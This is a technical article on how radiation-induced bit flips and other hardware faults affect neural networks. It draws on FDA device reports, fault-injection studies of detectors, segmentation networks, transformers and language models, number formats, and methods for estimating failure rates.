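The FDA also collects reports of injuries and malfunctions in a database called MAUDE. Reuters reporters counted at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about devices on the FDA's list of AI products (*As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, Tuoi Tre News, 2026). At least 115 of them, or 8%, mention problems with software, algorithms or programming. The rest cannot be assumed to describe hardware faults, because the person filing a report often cannot know the cause. The FDA warns that the reports often lack detail, cannot establish blame on their own, and sometimes describe the same incident more than once.

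The most serious cases in the investigation involve TruDi, a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. In the roughly three years before its maker added machine learning in 2021, the FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. The agency has since received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, including injuries to at least 10 people. Most of the injuries allegedly happened after TruDi showed surgeons the wrong position for an instrument inside the patient's head.

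Wider use alone could have increased the number of reports, but nobody has published how many operations took place before and after the change. A wrong position could come from a displaced sensor, a poor match between the scan and the patient's head, a software bug, a network that misidentifies anatomy, or a corrupted number. The cause is unknown because the reports do not show which of these occurred. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns TruDi, says there is no credible evidence that the system or its AI caused any injury.

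Two patients who had strokes after their operations are suing. A lawyer for one of them told a judge that the surgeon's records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". Reuters could not verify this. If the claim is true, the surgeon did not catch the error in time. He had much less opportunity to catch it during an operation than a radiologist has when reading a scan.

In another report, a complainant said that Sonio Detect, which analyses prenatal ultrasound images, was mislabelling parts of the fetus. The complainant blamed the algorithm and did not mention harm to a patient. Repeated mislabelling would fit poor performance or a bug better than a transient hardware fault, but a corrupted weight could also cause it, and the report contains no test that would rule that out. The owner, Samsung Medison, says the report does not indicate a safety issue.

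Users can also report errors that did not occur. At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic's implanted heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed only one event. It attributed some of the others to the way data was displayed and some to "user confusion", but declined to explain each case fully. These monitors do not read images, and Medtronic was reviewing its own device, but the case shows that identifying the cause of a reported error can depend heavily on records that only the manufacturer has.

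Reports of this kind over-represent errors that somebody noticed. A user can see a wrong label on a fetal ultrasound, but if software misses a small tumour and the radiologist misses it too, nobody has a reason to file a report.

### Poor performance is the better-documented cause

Direct evidence shows that medical networks fail even when their hardware works correctly. In the retinopathy test, the system's specificity, the share of healthy people it correctly cleared, fell from over 90% to 73% on data from outside its original source. MedTech Dive also describes a 2018 study by researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, in which networks trained to find pneumonia on X-rays from one or two institutions did poorly on X-rays from elsewhere. These systems are old, but the problem has persisted. A March 2025 review cited by Healthcare Brew found that even AI programs with strong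 results before approval often do worse in varied clinical settings.

A rough calculation suggests that hardware faults would cause far fewer errors than the fall in specificity, which means more than 17 extra false alarms for every 100 healthy people. If a chip has a rate of 5,000 FIT, as in Intel's example, and every upset flips a bit in a weight that stays flipped until the hospital restarts the program at the end of the month, each error would last 15 days on average. About 0.2% of scans would then go through a network with a flipped bit (0.000005 upsets per hour × 360 hours), and most of those bits would not change the result.

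For an ordinary chip, then, poor performance is likely to cause far more errors than radiation. The calculation doesn't apply to a defective chip.

### Fault injection on medical images

In fault injection, researchers deliberately introduce hardware errors and observe what the network does. A short search of arXiv and PubMed found no such study of a network that reads X-ray, CT or MRI scans, though some may exist. *Resilience of Deep Learning applications* (2023), a systematic review whose later version covers 220 articles up to March 2024, does not settle whether they do, because its search of the Scopus database excluded medicine and health as subject areas.

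Related work does not cover medical images. *Hardware faults that matter* names medical image analysis as a safety-critical use of object detection, but its experiments use everyday and driving scenes. *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (2024) examines the kind of network used to outline tumours, but focuses on driving and aerospace applications.

In the closest experiment, Adam, Mohamed and Ibrahim trained the neural network DenseNet201 to recognise seven types of surgical instrument in video frames from gall-bladder operations (*A Selective Mitigation Technique of Soft Errors for DNN Models*, 2021). They flipped single bits or inserted random values while the network ran on a GTX 980, a consumer GPU from 2014. They describe 1,000 injections, but it is unclear whether this is the total or the number for each of the three places they targeted.

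| Where the fault occurred | Instrument label changed | No effect on the output | Crash, or same label with different probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored value in a register | 0.70% | 56.60% | 42.70% |
| Address for an instruction's result | 2.20% | 66.15% | 31.65% |
| Result of an instruction | 16.49% | 52.59% | 30.92% |

On average, 6.46% of the injected faults changed the label. This average treats the three kinds of fault as equally common, but in a real chip some may be more common than others. Some of the figures are also based on very few changed labels. Even if each row had 1,000 injections, 0.70% would be only seven changed labels, and the true rate could plausibly be between 0.3% and 1.4%.

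Adam and colleagues then ran the most vulnerable parts of the program three times and took the majority result, which reduced the average to 0.21%. In another paper on the same network, Adam reports a similar drop, from 4.42% of injected faults to 0.14%.

The experiment shows that a flipped bit can change how a network labels a surgical image, but it did not measure clinical effects. A wrong instrument name in one frame may not affect the operation. The network also mislabeled a third of its test images without any hardware fault, so ordinary inaccuracy would be the bigger concern for a surgeon who relied on it.

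Adam and colleagues justify their work by stating that 1,078 adverse events reported to the FDA, 10.1% of the total, were soft errors, and that these included 52 injuries and two deaths. Their source is *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (2016), in which Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues used a language-processing program to analyse MAUDE reports on surgical robots from 2000 to 2013.

Adam and colleagues' figure for soft errors is probably a misreading. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* summarises the same analysis of 10,624 reports. The most common malfunctions were burnt or broken pieces of instruments falling into the patient (14.7%), electrical arcing (10.5%) and instruments activating unintentionally (8.6%). System and software errors of every kind made up 5.0%, half the share that Adam and colleagues attribute to soft errors alone. An instrument moving when it should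 not is "unintended" behaviour, but a flipped bit is not necessarily the cause. As with Tempe, researchers have cited real injuries as evidence of a hardware problem that the record does not establish.

### Why results from driving may not carry over

Without studies on scans, it is unclear whether error rates from networks that detect cars and pedestrians apply to medical imaging. They may not, partly because lesions can be much smaller in the image. A lesion 5 mm across, on a CT slice with 0.7 mm pixels, covers about 40 of the slice's 262,144 pixels. After the network has halved the image's width and height three times, the lesion is less than one cell wide. An error in the few activations that represent it could make the network miss it, whereas a nearby pedestrian covers thousands of pixels and affects many activations. However, a random bit flip is also less likely to hit those few activations.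 Only an experiment on scans could determine which effect is larger.

Scans are also three-dimensional. A head scan with 300 slices has nearly 79 million points, about 85 times as many as a 1280 × 720 camera image. Analysing it takes more computation, so faults have more opportunities to occur. But a network that examines each slice separately may detect the same lesion in several slices, so a temporary error in one slice won't necessarily cause the lesion to be missed, although a corrupted weight would affect every slice.

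Hospitals also have time to repeat an analysis. A program that needs 30 seconds per scan can process it twice in a minute. Comparing the two results would reveal most transient errors in activations, but not a flipped bit in a stored weight unless the program reloaded the weights between runs.

Human reviewers catch absurd results much more reliably than plausible ones, so plausible errors are more likely to reach patients. In *Hardware faults that matter*, a single flipped bit could add more than 100 false objects to an image. In radiology, a flipped bit that removed one small lesion would be more dangerous, even though it would change much less of the output.

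A study on scans would therefore need to measure harm to patients, such as minutes of delay for a missed bleed or the radiation dose a tumour actually receives. Researchers often score outlines with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the volume that two outlines share, divided by the sum of their volumes, so a perfect match scores 1. For the 30 mm tumour, a 5 mm shift lowers the score to 0.75, although the target still covers the whole tumour. If the patient also has a 10 mm tumour and a fault makes the network omit only that one, the score is 0.98, because the second tumour is so small. The omission scores much better than the shift, even though the plan would include no dose for the second tumour.

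## How one flipped bit changes what a network reports

Most of the faults that Adam and colleagues injected into their surgical network left its label unchanged, but some changed it completely. Much of the difference comes from how computers store numbers. A flipped bit can change a weight by less than a millionth of its value or multiply it by a 39-digit number, depending on the bit's position.

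### One weight in several number formats

The 32-bit floating-point format, FP32, was long the default for neural networks. It works like scientific notation in base 2. One bit holds the sign, eight bits hold an exponent E, and the remaining 23 bits (the mantissa) hold a whole number M, so that

value = ± 2^(E − 127) × (1 + M ÷ 2^23)

A weight of 0.05 equals 1.6 × 2⁻⁵, so E is 122, or 01111010 in binary. If the top exponent bit flips from 0 to 1, E becomes 250 and the weight becomes 1.6 × 2¹²³, about 1.7 × 10³⁷. If the last mantissa bit flips instead, the weight moves by only 2⁻²⁸, or about 4 × 10⁻⁹. Other flips fall in between:

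| Bit that flips | 0.05 becomes |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.05 |
| Top exponent bit (0 to 1) | 1.7 × 10³⁷ |
| Second exponent bit (1 to 0) | 2.7 × 10⁻²¹ |
| Sixth exponent bit (0 to 1) | 0.8 |
| Last exponent bit (0 to 1) | 0.1 |
| Top mantissa bit (1 to 0) | 0.034 |
| Last mantissa bit (1 to 0) | 0.049999997 |

Only one of the 32 possible flips makes this weight enormous. The next four exponent bits are already 1, as they are in many small numbers, so flipping one of them shrinks the weight towards zero. This usually does little harm, because the weight contributes one term to a sum of hundreds or thousands.

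The effect also depends on the stored number. The top exponent bit is 0 in every number between −2 and 2. If the number's magnitude is at least 1 but less than 2, flipping that bit fills the exponent with ones, which FP32 reserves for infinity and "not a number" (NaN). So 1 becomes infinity and 1.5 becomes NaN. Zero becomes exactly 2. In numbers with a magnitude of 2 or more, the bit is already 1, and flipping it shrinks them to almost zero.

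Integer formats limit how far a flipped bit can move a weight. The 8-bit format INT8 stores each weight as an integer from −128 to 127, which is multiplied by a step size that the designer chooses. With a step of 0.0125, the integer 4 (00000100 in binary) represents 0.05. The top bit counts as −128, so flipping it turns 4 into −124, and the weight becomes −1.55. The weight now has the wrong sign and 31 times its original magnitude, but no flip can take it outside the range from −1.6 to about 1.6.

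Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022) show in *Statistical Modeling of Soft Error Influence on Neural Networks* that flipping the top bit of an INT8 value shifts it by the limit of the range the format is set to cover, and flipping the next bit shifts it by half as much. Doubling the range therefore doubles the error. Even the smallest INT8 flip changes 0.05 to 0.0625, a larger effect than flipping one of the last bits of an FP32 mantissa.

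In floating-point formats the number of exponent bits matters most. *RangeGuard* (2026) gives the rule that flipping exponent bit p, counting from 0 at the lowest, multiplies or divides the value by 2 to the power 2^p. Each extra exponent bit therefore squares the largest possible factor. Applied to 0.05, rounded to the nearest value in each format, the rule gives these results:

| Format | Exponent bits | 0.05 after its most damaging flip |
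|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 1.7 × 10³⁷ |
| BF16 (16-bit) | 8 | 1.7 × 10³⁷ |
| FP16 (16-bit) | 5 | about 3,300 |
| FP8 with four exponent bits | 4 | 13 |
| INT8 with a step of 0.0125 | none | −1.55 |

BF16 is now common in training because it covers the same range as FP32 in half the memory. A network stored in BF16 has half as many bits that a particle could flip, but the same number of top exponent bits, so switching from FP32 removes only bits whose flips do less harm.

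*From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) ranks floating point as the most fragile representation, integers as much more robust, and binary networks, whose weights are all +1 or −1, as the most robust. It ranks integer formats lower if a flip can also hit the scale factor, the stored step size that converts integers back to real values. If the scale factor is a floating-point number, one flip can multiply every weight that uses it. In tests that injected faults, *The Weight of a Bit* (2026) found that the range of the weights grew about 10³⁹-fold in FP32 and 10⁶-fold in FP16, but stayed bounded in integer formats.

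These examples change one bit at a time. According to *UniCASE* (2026), this is a fair model of most memory upsets, although a particle becomes more likely to disturb two or three neighbouring cells at once as chips shrink.

### Where the wrong value goes next

Suppose the weight of 1.7 × 10³⁷ is in a convolutional layer, which multiplies it by an incoming activation. If that activation is 0, the product is 0 and the error disappears. Zeros are common because rectification replaces negative numbers with zero. If the activation is 0.5, the product is about 8.5 × 10³⁶, and the other terms in the sum no longer matter.

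The effect depends on the sign of the weight. If the original weight was −0.05, the corrupted sum is a huge negative number, which rectification turns into 0, so later layers lose that value instead of receiving an extreme one. If the weight was positive, the huge sum passes through unchanged, and max-pooling makes this worse because it always selects the corrupted value.

An error in one activation spreads gradually through later layers. If the next layer has 32 filters that each cover 3 × 3 positions, one wrong activation can affect 9 positions in each of 32 output channels, or 288 activations. A second such layer widens the affected area to 5 × 5 positions.

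A corrupted weight affects much more of a layer's output than a corrupted activation does, because a convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position. In the first layer, the network may use that weight more than 900,000 times on a 1280 × 720 image. Unlike a corrupted activation, the weight also stays wrong for later images.

Huang and colleagues modelled how moderate-sized errors from many neurons add up. In their model, the error stays roughly constant from layer to layer relative to the normal spread of the activations, so adding layers alone doesn't dilute it. The model ignores rectification and treats weights and activations as independent, which makes it a better guide to typical errors than to a single value of 10³⁷.

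Many networks also normalise their activations, which means shifting and rescaling them to a standard range. Whether this hides an error depends on the kind of normalisation. Batch normalisation, common in convolutional networks, computes

output = γ × (input − μ) ÷ σ + β

where μ and σ are an average and a spread from the training data, and γ and β are learned constants. Since μ and σ don't respond to the current image, a huge input gives a huge output, and dividing by a small σ makes it larger still.

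Layer normalisation, common in transformers, rescales activations using their current average and spread. If a flipped bit raises one of 1,024 activations to 1,000 while the others are around 1, the spread rises to about 31. The wrong value shrinks to about 32, which later layers may tolerate. But the other 1,023 shrink by the same factor, so the network loses much of the contrast between them.

### A single bias can relabel most of a street scene

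In *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation*, Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe tested how single-bit flips affect a U-Net, a network that assigns a class to every pixel in an image. The network they tested had 31 million parameters and labelled driving scenes. They injected 155,000 flips, mainly into the sign, the exponent and the top few mantissa bits, and measured the share of pixels in ten test images that changed class.

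The effect is clearest in the last layer, which has six biases, one for each class. At every pixel, the network adds each bias to the score of its class, then assigns the pixel to the class with the highest score. All six biases had magnitudes below 1, so flipping the top exponent bit of any one makes its magnitude enormous. The network then assigns every pixel to that class if the bias is positive, and none if it is negative.

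The damage depends on how common the class is. If the flipped bit makes a class that covers 16% of the pixels win everywhere, the other 84% are mislabeled, while suppressing a class that covers 4% mislabels only that 4%. By this reasoning, an average of 37% of pixels should change class across the six biases, and the experiment gave 34%. The share of wrong pixels for a single bias ranges from zero to more than four-fifths.

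The parameters most sensitive to bit flips were the γ constants in batch normalisation. Most were between 0.1 and 2, so flipping the top exponent bit produced infinity, NaN or a value so large that the next division overflowed. Engineers can remove these constants by merging batch normalisation into the preceding layer's weights and biases before deployment, but doing so also enlarged some biases and made them more sensitive to bit flips.

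The effect of a flip also depended on its location. A U-Net has shortcuts that carry early results directly to later layers, and errors in early weights reached the output through these shortcuts. The deepest layers contributed almost nothing to the result, so flips there had little effect unless they produced NaN.

Converting the network to INT8 removed infinity and NaN values, and bit flips in the 8-bit weights then had little effect. But the conversion tool kept the biases as 32-bit integers. The last layer's biases ranged from −25,983 to 2,355, and flipping the second-highest bit of one changed it by more than a billion. Flips in the upper bits of these biases made the network mislabel a weighted average of about 38% of pixels, slightly more than in the FP32 version.

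The team also pruned the network, removing 99% of its parameters with almost no loss of accuracy. A flip was more likely to harm the pruned network, because many of the removed parameters were ones a flip could change harmlessly. But the pruned network uses only a hundredth as much memory, so a particle is less likely to hit it.

### Three object detectors and 50,000 flips

A detector can fail in more ways than a classifier, since it may miss some objects, report others that aren't there and still detect the rest correctly. In *Hardware faults that matter*, Qutub, Geissler and colleagues tested YOLOv3, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN, all from 2018 or earlier. They used everyday photographs from CoCo and driving scenes from Kitti and Lyft. They tested YOLOv3 on all three datasets, Faster R-CNN on CoCo and Kitti, and RetinaNet on CoCo alone.

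The team took 1,000 images from each dataset and injected 50,000 random single-bit flips, treating activations and weights separately. All numbers were in FP32, and all flips were in convolutional layers. For each image, the team compared the faulty result with the fault-free one.

They scored the results with a measure of their own, the Image-wise Vulnerability Metric for Object Detection (IVMOD). It has one version for silent data corruption (SDC) and one for detected uncorrectable errors (DUE):

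IVMOD_SDC = (1/N) × Σ [(FP_corr ≠ FP_orig or FN_corr ≠ FN_orig) and no infinity or NaN]

IVMOD_DUE = (1/N) × Σ [infinity or NaN]

The sum covers N processed images, and each bracket equals 1 if its condition is true and 0 otherwise. FP is the number of false positives in an image (boxes with no matching object), and FN is the number of false negatives (objects with no matching box). Both are counted with the fault (corr) and without it (orig). A box matches an object if it has the right class and the area they share is at least half the area they cover together.

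IVMOD measures the share of images that a fault alters, but not how badly it alters them, so an image with one lost pedestrian counts the same as an image with 300 phantom cars. Because it relies on counts, it also misses a fault that replaces one false box with another elsewhere. A flip that corrects a mistake still counts as corruption.

On average, single flips in activations silently corrupted the output for 0.4% to 1.8% of images, depending on the detector and dataset, and flips in weights did so for 1.5% to 4.2%. Detected errors were rarer, at about 0.9% for activation flips in YOLOv3 and 0.1% or less elsewhere. At least 95% of the flips therefore had no effect that the metric measures.

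When a flip did corrupt an image, the damage was often severe. These are averages over the silently corrupted images only:

| Detector and dataset | False objects added (activation flip) | Correct detections lost (activation flip) | False objects added (weight flip) | Correct detections lost (weight flip) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, CoCo | 333 | 42.2% | 198 | 23.3% |
| YOLOv3, Kitti | 36 | 41.3% | 59 | 21.7% |
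| YOLOv3, Lyft | 174 | 46.6% | 145 | 21.3% |
| RetinaNet, CoCo | 33 | 16.1% | 7 | 4.0% |
| Faster R-CNN, CoCo | 0 | 25.3% | 0 | 9.6% |
| Faster R-CNN, Kitti | 0 | 33.3% | 0 | 29.6% |

When a flip corrupted an image at all, YOLOv3 commonly reported more than 100 false objects on two of the datasets. The worst images reached the limit of 1,000 detections. The more extreme figure, a loss of about 90% of correct detections, comes from the most damaging bit positions in some of the models.

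The harm depends on more than the number of false boxes. Weight flips in YOLOv3 added fewer false boxes on Kitti than on CoCo, but they were large enough to cover 81% of the image, compared with 40% on CoCo. Faster R-CNN added no false objects on average but lost real ones, which is much harder for a driver or a monitoring program to notice.

For weights, almost all the phantom objects came from flips in the top exponent bit, a pattern Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021) had already found in image classifiers. For activations, the top three exponent bits mattered. Activations are often larger than weights. An activation of 5, for example, has a 0 in its second exponent bit, and flipping that bit multiplies the activation by 2⁶⁴.

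### Why average precision misleads

Researchers usually score detectors by average precision (AP). They pool the detections from all the test images and sort them by confidence. After each detection in the list, they calculate precision, the share of detections so far that are correct, and recall, the share of real objects found so far. AP is the area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over the object classes. The common version, AP50, uses the overlap rule described above.

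This score can greatly exaggerate a fault's effect. With weight flips, the AP50 of YOLOv3 on Kitti fell from 89.4% to 34.4%, but in an example from the same detector and dataset, only 3.2% of the 1,000 images had corrupted detections. At 59 phantom boxes each, those 32 images would contribute nearly 1,900 false detections. The phantom boxes had confidence close to 1, so they ranked at the top of the pooled list and lowered the score for the 968 good images as well.

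Average precision (AP) can also hide a fault. Activation flips changed the AP50 of Faster R-CNN on KITTI by less than 0.1%, but 0.7% of the images lost an average of a third of their correct detections. That is only about 0.2% of the correct detections across all images (0.007 × 0.33), too few to show in the score. For a car, losing a third of the objects in one frame is worse than losing one object in each of several unrelated frames, but AP doesn't distinguish between the two.

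### A bit stuck for 126 frames

A false box in one frame may do no harm, because a car's tracking software can ignore objects that vanish immediately. Qutub and colleagues therefore also tested permanent faults on video. They ran YOLOv3 on a Lyft sequence of 126 front-camera frames, about four seconds long, and held one exponent bit at 1 throughout each run. They tested 1,000 random faults in activations and 1,000 in weights, then rescaled the results to cover all 32 bit positions.

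A simple tracker counted an error as persistent if it occupied roughly the same place in at least 10 of the last 15 frames (half a second of video). By this test, 1.8% of the activation faults and 3% of the weight faults produced persistent false objects. For false objects covering more than 15% of the image, the figures were 0.9% and 2.9%.

Most stuck bits produced no persistent false object, but the persistent ones caused by stuck weight bits were usually very large. A fault in the top exponent bit of a weight had a 96% chance of producing a persistent false object, and these objects covered more than 81% of the image on average. Since one bit in 32 is the top exponent bit, such faults alone account for the overall figure of 3% (0.96 ÷ 32).

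The detector also persistently missed real objects, though much less often. In severe cases it kept missing more than 60% of the area that its correct detections had covered. These results come from one detector and one short stretch of road, so the percentages could differ a lot in other traffic.

### Tolerant of most flips, ruined by a few

Most flips in these experiments did nothing, but a single flip could make a network fill an image with detections of nonexistent cars. Researchers can therefore cite the experiments as evidence either that neural networks are inherently fault-tolerant or that they are fragile.

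The two views are compatible because the effect of a flip depends on which bit it hits. A random flip in an FP32 weight has a 1 in 32 chance (3.1%) of hitting the top exponent bit, which is within the 1.5% to 4.2% range that Qutub and colleagues measured for silent corruption from weight flips. In two small networks tested in *Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions* (2025), that bit accounted for about 91% and 93% of the flips that reduced accuracy by more than 10%.

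A network's redundancy lets it tolerate missing values and small errors, but not enormous ones. Losing a neuron sets its contribution to zero, and a sum of 1,000 products hardly changes when one of them becomes zero. If a flipped bit turns one of those products into 10³⁷, the other 999 become irrelevant.

This also explains why networks often seem robust as errors accumulate and then fail suddenly. If any flip in a top exponent bit ruined an FP32 network and no other flip mattered, the network would survive n random flips with probability (31/32)^n. It would survive one flip 97% of the time, 22 flips about half the time, and 100 flips only 4% of the time. Real networks are less clear-cut because rectification hides some of the dangerous flips and flips in other bits can also do harm.

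Published thresholds for this collapse vary widely. Huang and colleagues cite one experiment in which accuracy dropped sharply at a bit error rate of 10⁻⁷ (one wrong bit in ten million) and another in which it held until 10⁻⁵. They consider both results correct and attribute the hundredfold difference mainly to how each team converted its network to a compact number format. A network's reported error tolerance is therefore hard to interpret unless the number format is also given.

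### Transformers and language models

The experiments on detectors and segmentation used convolutional networks. Many newer vision systems use transformers, which divide an image into patches and use attention to set how strongly each patch influences the others. In *Soft Error Reliability Analysis of Vision Transformers*, Xue, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared four transformers with two convolutional ResNets, all in INT8. They flipped bits in the results of multiplications and additions while the networks classified 10,000 images.

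ResNet18's accuracy began to fall at a bit error rate of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. For two of the transformers, Swin-T and CaiT, the drop began at about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the transformers' accuracy generally fell more gradually. One reason is softmax, which turns attention scores into shares between 0 and 1. A very wrong score can direct all the attention to the wrong patch, but softmax cannot output a huge number. The feed-forward blocks, which have no such limit, were the most fragile part.

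A threefold difference is small compared with the effect of number format. The effect of a flip also follows the usual pattern across bit positions. *Zero Memory Overhead Approach for Protecting Vision Transformer Parameters* (2025) found that flipping a few of the lowest-order bits in a vision transformer's parameters hardly affects accuracy.

The most detailed recent evidence comes from language models. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested six small models from the GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, with 0.1 to 3.2 billion parameters, on an A100 GPU. The researchers flipped bits in the registers that GPU instructions read. A single flip disrupted 21.7% of runs on average, and eight flips disrupted 85.6%.

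These rates look much worse than those for the object detectors, but the two experiments flipped bits in different places. Registers hold memory addresses as well as weights and activations, and a wrong address often crashes the program. Most of the disrupted runs ended in a detected error of this kind. Qutub and colleagues changed only weights and activations, so their experiment could not produce such crashes.

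As before, flips in the low-order bits silently changed the output less often (in less than 1% of runs) than flips in the top exponent bit (in up to 24%). In one case that Chai and colleagues traced, a flip multiplied a value of about 0.2 by 2¹²⁸, turning it into 6.8 × 10³⁷. They counted any changed word or word fragment as silent corruption, so some of the changed outputs may still have been acceptable answers.

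Errors in the layer that chooses the next word were the most likely to affect the output, because little computation follows that could mask them. Errors in layer normalisation were the least likely to affect it, at a rate generally under 2%. Within each model family, the larger version failed less often overall. But all six models are tiny by 2026 standards, and the trend may not hold for models hundreds of times larger.

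### Upsets that raised accuracy

Some bit flips make a network more accurate. Yang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancement of Deep Neural Network Recognition on MPSoC with Single Event Upset*, ran five versions of a small network that recognizes handwritten digits on a reconfigurable chip. They flipped 50,000 bits, one at a time, in the memory that defines each version's circuit. Between 7.5% and 10.5% of the flips changed the accuracy, and 24% to 33% of those improved it.

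Training leaves the weights close to good values, but not at the best ones for a particular set of test images. A small random change can therefore correct a few of the network's mistakes on borderline digits as well as cause new ones. This network used 8-bit numbers, so a flipped weight bit could not produce the enormous values possible in FP32.

Yang and colleagues propose deliberately flipping bits as a way to improve a network that takes few resources, and they report a best improvement of 8.72%. That figure is the reduction in misread digits, which fell from 413 to 377 out of 10,000. Accuracy rose by 0.36 percentage points, from 95.87% to 96.23%. They chose that flip as the best of 50,000 using the same 10,000 images on which they measured the gain, so part of the gain is probably luck and might disappear on new digits.

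## How fault injection turns bit flips into a failure rate

The experiments on detectors estimate how often a flipped bit does harm, but not how often a bit flips in the first place. A failure rate needs both numbers. Li, Hari and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications*, combined them in a simple formula:

FIT = sum over all components of (raw rate per megabit × size in megabits × chance that a flip corrupts the output)

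The raw rate depends on physics and manufacturing, and the size on the chip's design. Fault injection usually supplies only the last factor.

### The 2017 calculation

Li and colleagues applied the formula to Eyeriss, a published accelerator design with a large shared buffer and a small memory for weights beside each arithmetic unit. They did not have the circuit description, so they modified a neural-network simulator and matched each line of its code to a part of the hardware. They then ran four image classifiers, flipped one bit per run, and counted a corruption whenever the top-ranked label changed. They injected 3,000 faults into each component.

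For the raw rate they used 20.49 FIT per megabit, which they extrapolated from a published measurement on an older generation of chips. With 16-bit fixed-point numbers, they got these results:

| Network | Flips in the weight memories that changed the label | FIT, weight memories | FIT, all buffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet | 66.37% | 62.74 | 156.6 |
| AlexNet | 3.17% | 3.00 | 3.2 |
| CaffeNet | 2.87% | 2.71 | 2.8 |
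| NiN | 4.13% | 3.90 | 3.9 |

The arithmetic units added less than 1 FIT in every case. They have far fewer bits than the buffers, and they use a wrong value once, whereas a buffer may supply the same wrong value many times.

Li and colleagues concluded that an unprotected accelerator can exceed automotive limits by orders of magnitude. But in this table, only ConvNet exceeds 10 FIT, a target they cite for the whole chip. ConvNet is a five-layer network that sorts tiny pictures into ten classes and would not be used to drive a car. The three larger networks would use about a third of the allowance, which is still a lot for one part of a chip.

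The result also depends heavily on the assumed memory size. The paper lists 1,344 weight memories of 3.52 kilobytes each, which would give AlexNet 24 FIT rather than the published 3. All the published rates match memories an eighth of that size.

The calculation covers only part of the computer in a car, because it leaves out control circuits, the main processor, main memory and the connections between them. Later methods differ mainly in which parts they cover.

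### Particle beams

The most physical method is to run the network on a real chip in a beam of neutrons or other particles. The experimenters count wrong outputs and crashes, and divide by the number of particles per square centimetre. This gives the chip's cross-section, the effective area of the target it presents:

FIT = (errors ÷ beam particles per cm²) × natural particles per cm² per hour × 10⁹

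Suppose a chip makes 100 errors while exposed to 10¹¹ neutrons per square centimetre. At the sea-level flux that Texas Instruments gives, 13 neutrons per square centimetre per hour, its error rate would be 13 errors per billion hours, or 13 FIT. Natural radiation would take almost 900,000 years to deliver that many neutrons.

A beam test measures the raw rate and the chance of corruption together, and it reaches every circuit in the beam, including those that no simulation describes. Ruospo, Luza and colleagues rate it the most precise and the most expensive of the methods they compare in *Pros and Cons of Fault Injection Approaches for the Reliability Assessment*. Experimenters need special hardware and time at a radiation facility, and they can rarely reuse the chips.

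Experimenters also learn little from the beam about why an output was wrong, because they cannot watch most signals inside the chip. The beam does not reproduce manufacturing defects or years of wear. Some published beam results are shares rather than rates. For example, Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues found that 61% of errors were critical in their worst case, but this figure can't be converted to FIT without the number of errors per neutron.

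### Simulating the circuit

Chip designers describe a circuit in code that specifies what each register holds at each clock tick. Researchers can simulate this description, flip a bit in a chosen register at a chosen tick, and follow the error to the network's output.

Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network*, did this for a systolic array, a grid of multiply-and-add units that pass numbers to their neighbours every clock cycle. Weights and activations were stored in 8 bits and running sums in 32. Flips in the 8-bit registers almost never changed the predicted label, but flips in the 32-bit registers changed it in up to about 30% of cases, because those registers can hold much larger numbers and hold them for longer.

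The network mattered as much as the register. Bit flips in the worst register changed the label in about 25% of cases for a simple three-layer network reading handwritten digits, but in only about 2.5% for LeNet, a small convolutional network, on the same digits. When LeNet classified colour photographs instead, the figure rose to 30%. Jonckers and colleagues suggest that LeNet was less confident in its predictions on photographs, since it was right only 70.8% of the time, compared with 98.6% on digits. When a network is less confident, a smaller error can change the label.

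These networks are tiny because circuit simulation is slow. Ruospo, Luza and colleagues cite a seven-layer network that took about 25 minutes to process one image. At that speed, 9,604 injections, a common sample size, would take 167 days on one computer.

*ENFOR-SA* (Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this simulation time by running the network as ordinary software and simulating the circuit only for the small block of multiplications in which the fault occurs. Simulating a complete chip took 1 hour 16 minutes for the first layer of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier with 25.6 million weights. Simulating only the multiplier array took under 6 seconds, and the combined method was on average 6% slower than injecting faults in software alone.

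Tonetto and colleagues could therefore test ten full-size networks with nearly 42 million faults. They could also inject faults into control signals, which software does not represent. One such signal makes a unit pass its stored sum down the column, and if it switches on at the wrong moment, it corrupts that unit and every unit below it. But the tool doesn't simulate the memories around the array or the rest of the chip, and it needs the circuit description, which makers of commercial chips rarely publish.

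### Changing instructions on a graphics processor

Researchers who don't have a circuit description can still corrupt the results of instructions on a real GPU. NVBitFI, a tool from the chipmaker NVIDIA, inspects a program's instructions while the program runs and inserts code after selected ones to overwrite their results with wrong values. The program then continues at close to normal speed.

In *Reliability Assessment of Neural Networks in GPUs*, Guerrero-Balaguera, Galasso and colleagues (2022) extended the tool to permanent faults. They imitated a damaged register by forcing one of its bits to 0 or 1 every time the program wrote to the register, and a damaged arithmetic unit by corrupting the result of every instruction that used it.

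| Damaged part (network, GPU) | Crash or hang | Wrong label | Other change in the output | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register (LeNet, Jetson Nano) | 74.76% | 2.73% | 10.01% | 12.48% |
| Register (LeNet, RTX 3060 Ti) | 64.07% | 0.51% | 16.51% | 18.90% |
| Register (AlexNet, RTX 3060 Ti) | 63.36% | 2.70% | 15.26% | 18.68% |
| Floating-point unit (LeNet) | 3.96% | 0.56% | 3.92% | 91.56% |
| Special function unit (LeNet) | 16.93% | 10.37% | 2.98% | 69.71% |

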